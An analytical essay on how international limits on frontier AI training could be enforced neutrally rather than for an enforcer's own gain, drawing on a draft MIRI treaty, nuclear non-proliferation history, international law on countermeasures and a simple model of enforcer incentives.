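# Enforcing international AI restrictions: neutral and self-serving enforcement

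## What there is to enforce, and who could enforce it

An international AI restriction is a limit on developing or using artificial intelligence that several states accept together. Enforcement is everything states or international bodies do to make governments comply, from looking for violations to judging and responding to them. The enforcer is the state, coalition or body that decides on the response or carries it out. Enforcement is neutral if the response depends on what a state did, not on which state it is or what the enforcer gains. It is self-serving if whether or how the enforcer acts depends on what it would gain or lose by hurting the target.

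Neutral and self-serving enforcement are hard to separate in AI because most frontier development (work on the most capable current systems) happens in the US and China, which also have the most power to punish others. If either country penalises the other's AI industry, its own companies benefit, even if the violation was real. No binding international limit on frontier AI exists yet, so evidence about enforcement has to come from draft agreements, treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and controls that states impose unilaterally.

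### What a limit would restrict

Proposals usually start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Nobody can say in advance exactly how capable a model will turn out, but anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak reached in practice × seconds of training

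The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty, the MIRI draft. Under it, nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The ceiling is low by today's standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either would be illegal under the draft.

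A compute limit is hard to check unless somebody knows where the chips are. The MIRI draft therefore also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a developer gets half of that in practice, 16 chips perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ per second and would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The chip limit therefore puts a forbidden run more or less out of reach of a small hidden cluster. Such a cluster could still easily complete a run that requires approval, and inspectors would have to find that run some other way.

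Research is another target for enforcement. Training algorithms keep improving, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and a compute threshold that is safe today may not stay safe. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence and research that could defeat the verification methods. They would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. The research restrictions seem the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since a few people with a new idea leave far less evidence than a data centre does.

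Limits can also apply to deployment, meaning how people release or use a finished model. Examples include mandatory testing before release and a ban on letting AI launch military operations. The MIRI draft leaves the use of existing AI largely free. This benefits users but makes inspection harder, because the same chips can run existing models for customers or train new ones, and the two uses look much alike from outside the building.

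There are two reasons not to simply trust governments to comply. The first is that cheating could bring a large advantage. Scher and colleagues guess that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the US and China paused, the next developer would take their place in perhaps a couple of years. With leads that short, a state that cheated for a year could come out ahead of everyone who kept the rule. The second is that a government that has really stopped can't show it without letting others check, and its rivals, fearing a secret project, may restart their own programmes. Verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping a rule, therefore protects states that comply as well as catching those that cheat.

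### The four tasks of enforcement

Suppose a state declares that a data centre is for serving existing models to the public, but at night its engineers use the chips to train a new model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the MIRI draft's ceiling. (On the same assumptions as before, about 1,500 H100s could do this in three months of twelve-hour nights.) Other people have to complete four tasks before the state suffers any consequence.

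Whoever writes a rule with a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations must also define which operations count. They must decide whether to add two runs together if engineers train a model, stop, and later train it further. They must also decide whether to include the operations an older model used to produce training data for the new one. They can choose definitions that restrict a rival's methods more than their own.

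Enforcers have to gather evidence, which can come from records of chip sales, electricity use, satellite pictures, spies, whistleblowers and inspectors. Treaty writers often include challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to sites where another party suspects a violation.

Evidence rarely settles by itself whether a state has broken its obligations, because the accused state may answer that the power went to ordinary customers, or that there were two separate training runs, each under the limit. An authorised body then has to decide whether to make a noncompliance finding, which is a formal decision that the state is in breach.

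And they have to respond, with sanctions, a cut-off of chips, sabotage, military force or nothing at all.

One actor can carry out all four tasks, as the US does with its own export controls on AI chips, or a treaty can divide them among several. The division matters a good deal for neutrality, because careful inspectors are not enough if the only state able to respond has its own reasons to ignore a violation or punish it too harshly.

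### Older treaties and the bodies behind them

Nuclear arms control divides the tasks most clearly, and its institutions come up in nearly every discussion of AI limits. The rule is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The five states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the US, the Soviet Union, the UK, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to pursue disarmament, and all other members promise never to acquire any. India, Israel and Pakistan did not join, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

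The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gathers the evidence. Its inspectors check that the NPT's non-nuclear members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They report to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors, which can find a state in noncompliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council.

Unlike the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons for every member, including the great powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague carries out its inspections. Any member can demand a challenge inspection in another member's territory, though none has done so.

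The heaviest responses would come from the UN Security Council, which has 15 members and can authorise the use of force or order sanctions that every UN member must apply. Such a decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it. The permanent members are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons (Russia now holds the Soviet seat). They include the US and China, the main AI powers, so each could veto action against itself or a country it chose to shield.

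### The structure of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the US and China, that would try to bring in every other country rather than rely on the Security Council. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the US and China, but it could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. A technical body under the council would coordinate the restrictions and verification, while the US and China would also keep using their own intelligence services to check each other and everyone else.

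The coalition would first make offers to countries that hesitate to join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would then turn to sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and the inputs for making them. As a last resort, it would disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence.

One argument for so small a council is speed, since fewer parties have to agree before the rules change. Another is that an agreement that ignored the wishes of the US or China would probably never start. But neither member can outvote the other, so the council could never find either in breach unless the accused lost its vote. The two could act together quickly against smaller states, and as the leading AI powers, both would have a commercial interest in doing so.

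Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the US would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that there is currently no political will for such an agreement. They offer the draft as an end point to be reached in stages.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Nothing that governments signed or announced about AI in the autumn of 2026 creates a limit that anyone could enforce.

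The closest thing to a request for an enforcer came in September, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and shared reports of serious incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The number of states had grown to 32 by late November, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The US and China did not sign. Of the four tasks, the signatories want a body to do the first two and play some part in the third by convening states, but they don't assign the response to anyone.

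The US and China have preferred to deal with each other. After a summit in Washington in late September, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was to take place by November. A channel like this could help both governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. They might one day also use it to ask about compliance, but they don't yet have a shared rule to comply with.

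Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts differ on what they agreed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the ministry's account. Washington had not published its own readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

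American officials made the more definite claims, and made them orally. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day but gave no details of their content or timing, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. No written statement from the talks contains the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI).

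Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the scope of the understanding is unclear. He spoke of "any military decisions" and, in the same sentence, of "major military actions", a much narrower class. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that the governments still have to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also does not cover training compute, chips or research. Bessent said in the interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China, and three days before the summit his government had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips.

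Trump's guardrails with Xi seem at odds with his opposition to wider rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official had earlier said the US would press the other members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Trump may object less to limits than to outsiders applying them. If so, an AI counterpart of the IAEA is unlikely while he is in office, and any enforcement would fall to the US and China, the two governments with the most at stake.

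On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, HeadTopics reported. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described the summit's outcome as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

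A vote in the same week showed how little states agree even on the UN's part in the discussion. A General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gave 47 abstentions and reported objections from the US and the EU, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gave 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft, which excludes military uses, goes to the full Assembly in December. Adoption there would not create an enforceable limit either, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations.

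Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects tariffs to be a main subject. The UK then takes over the G20 presidency. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement.

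## How to tell neutral from self-serving enforcement

People who call an enforcer neutral may mean that it isn't acting for its own gain, that it follows the same procedure with everyone, or that similar violations end in similar penalties. Motive, procedure and outcome often go together, but an enforcer can do well on one and badly on another.

A state that enforces a rule out of self-interest may still be punishing a real violation, as a 1978 dispute over airline routes shows. France would not let the American airline Pan Am switch to different aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the US responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The US had a stake in the dispute because its own airline was losing business, but an independent arbitral tribunal held that France had broken the air agreement between the two countries. According to the United Nations'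 *Article 51. Proportionality*, a collection of commentary and rulings, the tribunal also found that the American response was not clearly disproportionate, even though it hit French carriers rather harder than the French refusal had hit Pan Am.

A state that is the real victim of a breach can still go too far in responding to it. Hungary refused to finish a system of dams on the Danube that it had agreed in 1977 to build with Czechoslovakia, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, agreed that Hungary was in breach. But it held that the diversion was also unlawful, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the Danube's resources.

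Equal penalties can also do unequal damage. Suppose a coalition imposes a one-year ban on chip exports to any state that trains a model above an agreed ceiling. A country without chip factories would lose nearly all its supply, while China could keep buying from its own manufacturers. Patten makes a similar distinction in the philosophical debate about whether a liberal state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of the good life. He separates neutral intentions, neutral effects and neutral treatment, which means that institutions accommodate the rival ideas equally. Equal treatment seems a more realistic aim for an enforcer than equal effects, because nobody can design a penalty that hurts every country equally.

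A selfish motive isn't always a bad sign. One state may want a rival to stop a secret training run because it fears the result, and another may want to damage the rival's AI industry. Both act out of self-interest, but the state that only fears the run has no reason to keep hurting its rival after the run stops.

### Impartiality in peacekeeping

Enforcers can't treat everyone equally in every respect, because violators would then face no penalty. The UN confronted this problem after its peacekeeping failures of the 1990s, when a panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi proposed that impartiality should mean adhering to the principles of the UN Charter and to the mission's mandate (United Nations, 2000). The panel warned that treating all parties equally, whatever they do, "can amount to a policy of appeasement". It also blamed the scale of the Rwandan genocide partly on the failure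 to use or reinforce the UN force already in the country.

United Nations guidance on peacekeeping principles compares a peacekeeper to a good referee, who favours neither team but penalises fouls. Similarly, a council enforcing AI limits may be neutral even if it cuts off chips to only one country, provided no other country broke the limit. Counting penalties by country therefore can't show whether enforcement is neutral unless it is also known which countries committed which violations.

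A referee usually sees the foul, though, and an enforcer often doesn't. The Brahimi panel had in mind a party that "clearly and incontrovertibly" violates a peace agreement, in words quoted by the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (2014), a forum of humanitarian organisations. (The forum objected that aid workers mean something quite different by impartiality. For them it traditionally means giving help according to need alone.)

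Few violations are clear-cut. In *Taking Sides in Peacekeeping*, Paddon Rhoads (2016) studied the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where UN helicopters fired sixteen rockets at a militia camp in March 2005. The operation killed an estimated fifty rebels, and the force's commander maintained that his troops had been impartial. Paddon Rhoads investigated such claims and found that the people involved often disagreed about who was the perpetrator and who was the victim, that some militias adopted the language of protecting civilians to look legitimate, and that the UN force in effect became one of many warring parties.

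The comparison may be too pessimistic for AI, since inspectors can measure compliance with a compute limit and had nothing similar to measure in the Congo's war. But loyalty to a mandate makes an enforcer neutral only if the parties accept the mandate and somebody can establish the facts. Otherwise, even an enforcer with honest motives will look like a participant to half the parties.

### Who may respond to a breach, and how far

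International law mostly leaves enforcement to the victims. The *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the basic rules. They aren't a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law. They cover countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break the enforcer's own obligations to the target, such as suspending a trade agreement. The law excuses a countermeasure if it responds to an actual breach, stays within certain limits, and doesn't involve force.

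Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. This is normally the state to which the violator owed the obligation, or one that the breach especially affects. But when several states share an obligation, a breach by one can injure all the others if it radically changes their position on continuing to comply. A secret training run above an agreed ceiling looks like such a breach, because it gives every other state a reason to restart its own programme. On this reading, each of the other parties to an AI agreement could take countermeasures on its own account, including the violator's keenest commercial rivals.

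The law is less clear about what uninjured states may do. If the rule protects a collective interest, they can demand that a violator stop. Whether they could also take countermeasures was uncertain when the International Law Commission (2001) surveyed the evidence and found only a few cases, mostly involving Western states. In 1998, for example, members of the European Community banned Yugoslav flights over the crisis in Kosovo. Britain's agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice, but the British government said that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice because of his human rights record.

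Lawyers still disagree about whether states may take countermeasures collectively. Lim and Mitchell, in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations*, argue that the law doesn't rule out countermeasures by coalitions against breaches of obligations owed to all states. Delerue, writing about cyberattacks, reports the complaint that a ban on collective action is unfair to states that lack the means to respond alone. The EU has nevertheless adopted an instrument against economic coercion, under which all its members carry out measures even if only one was injured. Jackson and Paddeu (2025), in *'To deter and counteract economic coercion'*, point out that the legal basis for the uninjured members' conduct is a problem.

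If only victims may respond to a violation, every enforcer has a stake in the case, and small victims may be too weak to act. Letting any state respond allows a powerful one to pick the violations that suit it. The International Law Commission acknowledged that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states makes this worse. It limited how states may use them because it could not guarantee a disinterested enforcer.

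Two gaps in these limits matter for AI. One is that they don't apply to retorsion, which is conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation. The Commission's examples include embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. If a government has no treaty duty to let its companies sell chips to another country, it can generally stop the sales for any reason, even if that country hasn't violated anything. The limits on countermeasures don't bind the government in that case, but they are still a useful standard for judging what it did.

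The other gap concerns states outside an agreement, which Scher and colleagues see as one of the main threats to their proposed treaty, alongside covert projects within member states. But a state that never accepted the ceiling doesn't breach an obligation by exceeding it, so a coalition couldn't justify countermeasures on that ground. It would have to rely on retorsion, some other legal duty, or the Security Council.

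States sometimes respond to a breach by ceasing to comply themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses agreements in which states build mechanisms into AI chips so that they can prove to each other how they use the chips. In the arrangement it describes, the hardware itself imposes no penalty. If one state broke the agreed norms, others would retaliate through other channels, probably by ceasing to verify and comply. This response matches the breach, but it also gives an excuse to any state that already wanted to leave the agreement.

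### Seven tests

Outsiders can seldom know an enforcer's motives, but they can check its behaviour. The limits on countermeasures and the idea of impartiality towards a mandate suggest seven tests. A neutral enforcer may fail one of them for an innocent reason, so any failure needs a closer look before anyone alleges bias.

An enforcer should respond to similar violations in similar ways. It would fail this test if it punished a rival but excused a friend for a violation of similar size and secrecy. A relevant difference between the cases could explain the unequal treatment innocently, for example if the friend confessed and opened its data centres while the rival expelled inspectors. Unequal treatment is the most common ground for complaint in practice. *International Law and State Allegations of Double Standards* (Lewis, 2025) draws on more than 900 statements in which governments made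 such complaints, explicitly or implicitly, at the UN General Assembly between 2000 and late 2024. Lewis defines the allegation as a claim that actors or cases in similar situations were treated unequally without a principled basis. He doesn't judge whether the complaints are true, but he warns against assuming that they are all made in bad faith.

The rule should also bind the enforcer. A state fails this test if it trains models above the ceiling it imposes on others or keeps inspectors out of its own facilities. Parties sometimes agree openly to unequal duties, as the members of the NPT did, so it matters whether the exemption was in the text before the dispute began. An exemption that the enforcer first claims when its own laboratories are about to be inspected is much more suspicious.

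Someone without a stake in the case should establish the facts. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If it is wrong about the violation, its countermeasure is itself a wrongful act, even if it acted in good faith. An accuser's refusal to let anyone check its evidence is a bad sign, and so is a record of accusations against rivals that independent inspectors often fail to confirm. But the accuser might be protecting a spy or concealing what its satellites can detect. Offering it a confidential review by people both sides accept can help show whether this is the reason, because an accuser worried only about its sources should have less reason to refuse.

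Under Article 51, the response must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. In the airline case the tribunal said it could make only a "very approximative appreciation" of this, and one arbitrator, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts that the American response was proportionate. Proportionality will be even harder to judge for AI violations, because the injury from a secret training run is mostly the risk of future harm. If a state ran one hidden cluster and the enforcer cut off chips to its hospitals and universities, the penalty would look excessive. But the enforcer might reasonably reply that the state had moved chips between civilian and secret sites before, and an auditor would have to check that claim.

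Penalties should end when the target complies again. Countermeasures are meant to induce compliance, not to punish, so the enforcer should choose reversible measures where possible. An enforcer that adds new demands after the target has met the old ones is probably using the penalty for another purpose, though it may have real doubts about whether the target has complied. A state can switch off a cluster in front of inspectors, but it can't easily prove that it kept no copy of the model it trained there. Because some doubt always remains, a self-serving enforcer can easily use it as a pretext for a permanent embargo. Parties can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance what evidence will be enough to lift a penalty.

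A neutral enforcer also accepts review. If the violation has stopped and a court with binding powers has the case, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures, unless the other side is obstructing the proceedings. A political body doesn't count as a court under this rule. The Commission says so of the Security Council, and the same reasoning would presumably exclude the MIRI draft's Executive Council. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is stricter and lets members retaliate only within its own dispute procedure. Refusing any review is evidence that an enforcer isn't neutral, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. A large training run might finish within weeks, and Article 52 allows urgent measures before the enforcer gives notice, but urgency can't explain why an enforcer still refuses review a year later.

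Finally, the enforcer should not profit from the penalty. Mexico once taxed soft drinks sweetened with anything other than cane sugar, ostensibly to make the US comply with its obligations under their trade agreement. The tax also benefited Mexico's sugar industry. According to the United Nations, an arbitral tribunal held in 2007 that the tax was not a valid countermeasure, because Mexico could have pursued its stated aim by other means without impairing the protection it owed to foreign investors. Profit alone is weak evidence of self-serving enforcement, because an enforcer almost always gains from penalizing an AI rival. It is stronger evidence if the enforcer passed over an equally effective option from which it would have gained less.

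### A model of the enforcer's choice

A toy model helps to show why one reform is rarely enough. Suppose an enforcer acts when

V + G − C > 0

where V is the value it places on upholding the rule in this case, G is its private gain from hurting the target, and C is what acting costs it, including lost trade and retaliation. G is negative if the enforcer loses when the target suffers, as it might with an ally. The numbers that follow are invented and only illustrate the logic.

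Let V be 4 for a real violation and 0 if the accused is innocent. Let G be 5 for a rival and −2 for a friend. Let C be 6 if the enforcer bears the whole burden of acting and 1 if other states share it.

| Target | V + G | Result when C = 6 | Result when C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty rival | 9 | 3, punished | 8, punished |
| Guilty friend | 2 | −4, spared | 1, punished |
| Innocent rival | 5 | −1, spared | 4, punished |
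| Innocent friend | −2 | −8, spared | −3, spared |

At the full cost, the enforcer punishes the guilty rival but not the friend who committed the same violation. The enforcer cares about the rule equally in both cases, but only the rival's punishment brings enough private gain to cover the cost. This is self-serving enforcement even though the rival was guilty.

Sharing the burden of enforcement gets both violators punished, but it also makes it worthwhile to punish a rival that did nothing wrong.

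No other level of cost would solve the problem. To punish the guilty friend, C must be below 2, and to spare the innocent rival it must be at least 5. More generally, a single cost can work only if V is greater than the difference between the private gains from punishing the rival and the friend, which here is 5 − (−2) = 7. An enforcer that cared about the rule twice as much (V = 8) would behave properly at a cost of 5.5. In AI the difference between these gains may be very large, so it would be unwise to count on a single cost working.

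Independent fact-finding can encourage neutral enforcement and discourage self-serving enforcement. Suppose other states share the burden only after an independent body has found a violation. The enforcer then bears a burden of 1 for punishing a guilty friend, and does it. It doesn't attack an innocent rival, because it would bear the full burden of 6 for a private gain of 5. But a false finding against the rival would cut that burden to 1 and leave the enforcer with a net gain of 4, so it has a reason to put pressure on the inspectors. Taking away the private gain would reduce this incentive. If the enforcer had to give up the 5, punishing an innocent rival would leave it 1 worse off even with the burden shared.

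In the model, enforcement can also be uneven without being self-serving. Let G be zero for everyone, and suppose the enforcer loses 3 by punishing a weak state and 6 by punishing a great power. With V at 4, it punishes the weak state and spares the great power, though it gains nothing from hurting either. This is selective enforcement, because similar violations meet different responses, and weak states have good reason to resent it. But since there is no private gain to remove, the remedy is to share the risks of confronting strong states.

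### Auditing a record of cases

A single case leaves plenty of room for excuses. A record of many cases leaves less, provided the auditor compares like with like.

The auditor should score how serious each violation was before looking at what happened to the violator. For a compute limit, the score could reflect how far the run exceeded the ceiling, how long it lasted, whether the state hid it, and whether the state had broken the limit before. The scorers should see the files without the countries' names if possible, since people tend to find an enemy's violations more serious. The auditor then pairs violations with similar scores and compares how long the enforcer took to respond, what it did, and when it stopped. Iran and South Korea, which both carried out undeclared nuclear work, are a well-known example of such a pair.

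The auditor should next measure political closeness. One common measure is the share of UN General Assembly votes on which the two governments agreed in the years before the violation. This measure is hard to rig for one case because the votes are public and cover nearly every country. The auditor should leave out votes on AI or on the dispute itself, and should use many votes because a government may side with its regional bloc on any one of them. Alliances are a second measure.

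An enforcer can also gain from penalizing a close ally. France was an American ally in 1978, but its airline still competed with American ones. An audit of AI enforcement would therefore need a separate measure of commercial rivalry, such as whether the target's companies sell chips or models in the same markets as the enforcer's.

Undetected violations are the hardest part of judging whether enforcement is neutral. Suppose an enforcer's rivals and friends each commit 20 violations. The enforcer points its satellites mostly at rivals, finds 10 of their violations and only 2 of its friends', and punishes every one it finds. The record of known cases looks even, although rivals were punished for half of their violations and friends for only a tenth. An audit should therefore also record where the enforcer looked. Inspecting sites chosen by lottery would help, because the choice wouldn't depend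 on whom the enforcer suspects, but these inspections can cover only known sites.

Enforcers' records are likely to miss more cases over time. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn that the compute required for dangerous capabilities may fall, so that more actors can break the rules. They argue that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement has to be under a control regime, which means stopping states and companies from acquiring uncontrolled resources, finding capacity outside the regime, and preventing escape from it. They also propose identifying the threshold at which each policy stops working. An auditor would want to know whether a policy reaches that threshold sooner in some countries than in others, because the enforcer's record will be missing more cases in the countries where it fails first.

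Even a good record may contain too few cases to tell neutral from self-serving enforcement. Suppose an auditor finds ten well-matched violations, five by rivals and five by friends, and the enforcer punished four of the rivals and one of the friends. Chance could produce a similar pattern, even though this one looks damning. Fisher's exact test measures how easily, by calculating the probability that at least four of the five punished would be rivals if closeness to the enforcer made no difference.

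There are 252 ways to choose five cases out of ten. Of these, 25 contain exactly four rivals and one friend (5 ways to choose the rivals times 5 ways to choose the friend), and one contains all five rivals. The probability of choosing at least four rivals by chance is therefore 26/252, or about 0.10. This one-sided value suits an auditor who suspected beforehand that the enforcer was hard on rivals. An auditor who would have been equally interested in the opposite pattern should double it to about 0.21. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a pattern more than chance.

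One disputed case can change the answer. If the fifth rival had been punished too, the one-sided p-value would drop to about 0.02. If a second friend had been punished instead, it would rise to about 0.26. Doubling the record to eight of ten rivals and two of ten friends punished would keep the proportions the same but lower the p-value to about 0.01.

A result of 0.10 doesn't show that the enforcer is neutral either. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of punishing each rival and a 20 per cent chance of punishing each friend. A record of five rivals and five friends would then reach the 0.05 standard only about 38 per cent of the time, so even this heavy bias would usually go undetected. An AI agreement may not produce even ten comparable violations in its first decade. The parties would have to rely on the tests for single cases and keep full records from the start of what each government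 knew, which options it considered and why it chose the one it did.

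## Writing a rule that does not favour its authors

An enforcer can apply a rule evenly and still favour itself if its own diplomats wrote the rule. International inspectors who follow the NPT exactly will cover all of Canada's nuclear plants and only a tiny fraction of America's. The inspectors aren't biased, because those are the treaty's terms. The text of a rule may reveal this kind of unfairness, since it shows whom the rule restrains and who can change it, but an audit of how the enforcer handled violations won't.

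### The NPT's two classes of state

The NPT reserves nuclear weapons for the five countries that had tested one before 1967. Governments began signing it in July 1968, too late for any other country to qualify. The five gained legitimacy for their weapons under international law, according to *The Nuclear Club*, and in exchange promised to reduce and ultimately eliminate them. The treaty also affirmed every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology.

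Tannenwald argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that states will tolerate unequal rules if there is a principled reason for the inequality. The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty provided one, because countries without nuclear weapons could see their disadvantage as temporary. They now complain that the treaty has become a way of managing the existing order for the benefit of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

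Enforcement is unequal too. The IAEA checks that other NPT members aren't building weapons, but no institution checks whether the five recognised nuclear states are disarming. The five have rejected proposals to create one, and they accept inspections only voluntarily. Enriching uranium for peaceful purposes doesn't in itself violate the NPT, so governments that condemned Iran's programme relied on its breaches of inspection agreements, and the five have far fewer duties under such agreements.

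The promise to share peaceful nuclear technology has also narrowed. The same plants can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so the US has encouraged some countries to give up enrichment. The United Arab Emirates agreed to do so. South Korea objected because the US already accepted enrichment by its other allies in Europe and Japan. There are good safety reasons for limiting the number of enrichment plants, but the countries that already have them give up little.

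### An exception for India

India, which never joined the NPT, tested its first nuclear device in 1974. Exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines came to rule out most nuclear trade with countries in India's position. India tested again in 1998, and the US imposed sanctions. But in July 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade if it separated its civilian plants from its military ones and opened the civilian plants to IAEA inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in September 2008.

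The deal gave inspectors access to more plants, which is partly why the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, supported it. Indian leaders thought it corrected an old injustice. But it let India keep its weapons and build more. Tannenwald attributes much of the American interest in the deal to a desire to sell nuclear technology and strengthen ties with a strategic partner.

Perhaps the worst flaw was that the exception named a country instead of setting conditions any country could meet. Pakistan, which also had nuclear weapons outside the NPT, asked for the same treatment and didn't get it. There was a respectable reason to refuse, since A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If the rule had included that reason as a general condition, such as a clean export record, Pakistan would have known what it had to change.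 Instead, Pakistan cited the exception as grounds for blocking talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons.

### Did the superpowers collude?

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) compares the US and the Soviet Union to a cartel. Each wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but neither wanted to restrain its own allies while the other superpower armed its friends. By colluding, they could share the burden of coercion and avoid being exploited. Coercing every country would still have been too great a burden, so they needed a bargain that most countries would keep voluntarily. On this account, the NPT needed both coercion and the bargain, and it substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

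The two governments had learned that new nuclear powers could disrupt alliances. France had become a difficult member of NATO, and China had fallen out with the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman support their argument with records of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and with a data set of how they reacted when countries failed to join or comply.

Declassified documents described in War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* show that the American and Soviet governments cooperated extensively. They shared sensitive intelligence, worked out rules for nuclear exports and met regularly to discuss countries that worried them. Non-nuclear states complained at the time of "superpower collusion". Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues more broadly that Cold War arms control served partly to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance.

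The motive is harder to prove, because two governments that simply feared nuclear war would also have shared intelligence and put pressure on the same countries. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017), a set of reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear West Germany, and to the point at which each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted stability.

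The superpowers' treatment of their friends is more revealing, since a state that wanted only dominance over its rivals would have spared its friends. The American record is mixed. Macdonald's review discusses research showing that Washington pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan harder than historians had thought, but this research does not refute the view that it went easier on valuable allies. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the US still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The collusion thesis therefore seems right that the superpowers cooperated, but their cooperation lapsed when one of them needed a client badly enough.

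Smaller countries may fear that the US and China will collude over AI, but they also have reason to fear that the two won't cooperate at all. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that superpower cooperation sustained the nuclear regime and that great-power rivalry is now eroding it.

### Who the MIRI draft would stop

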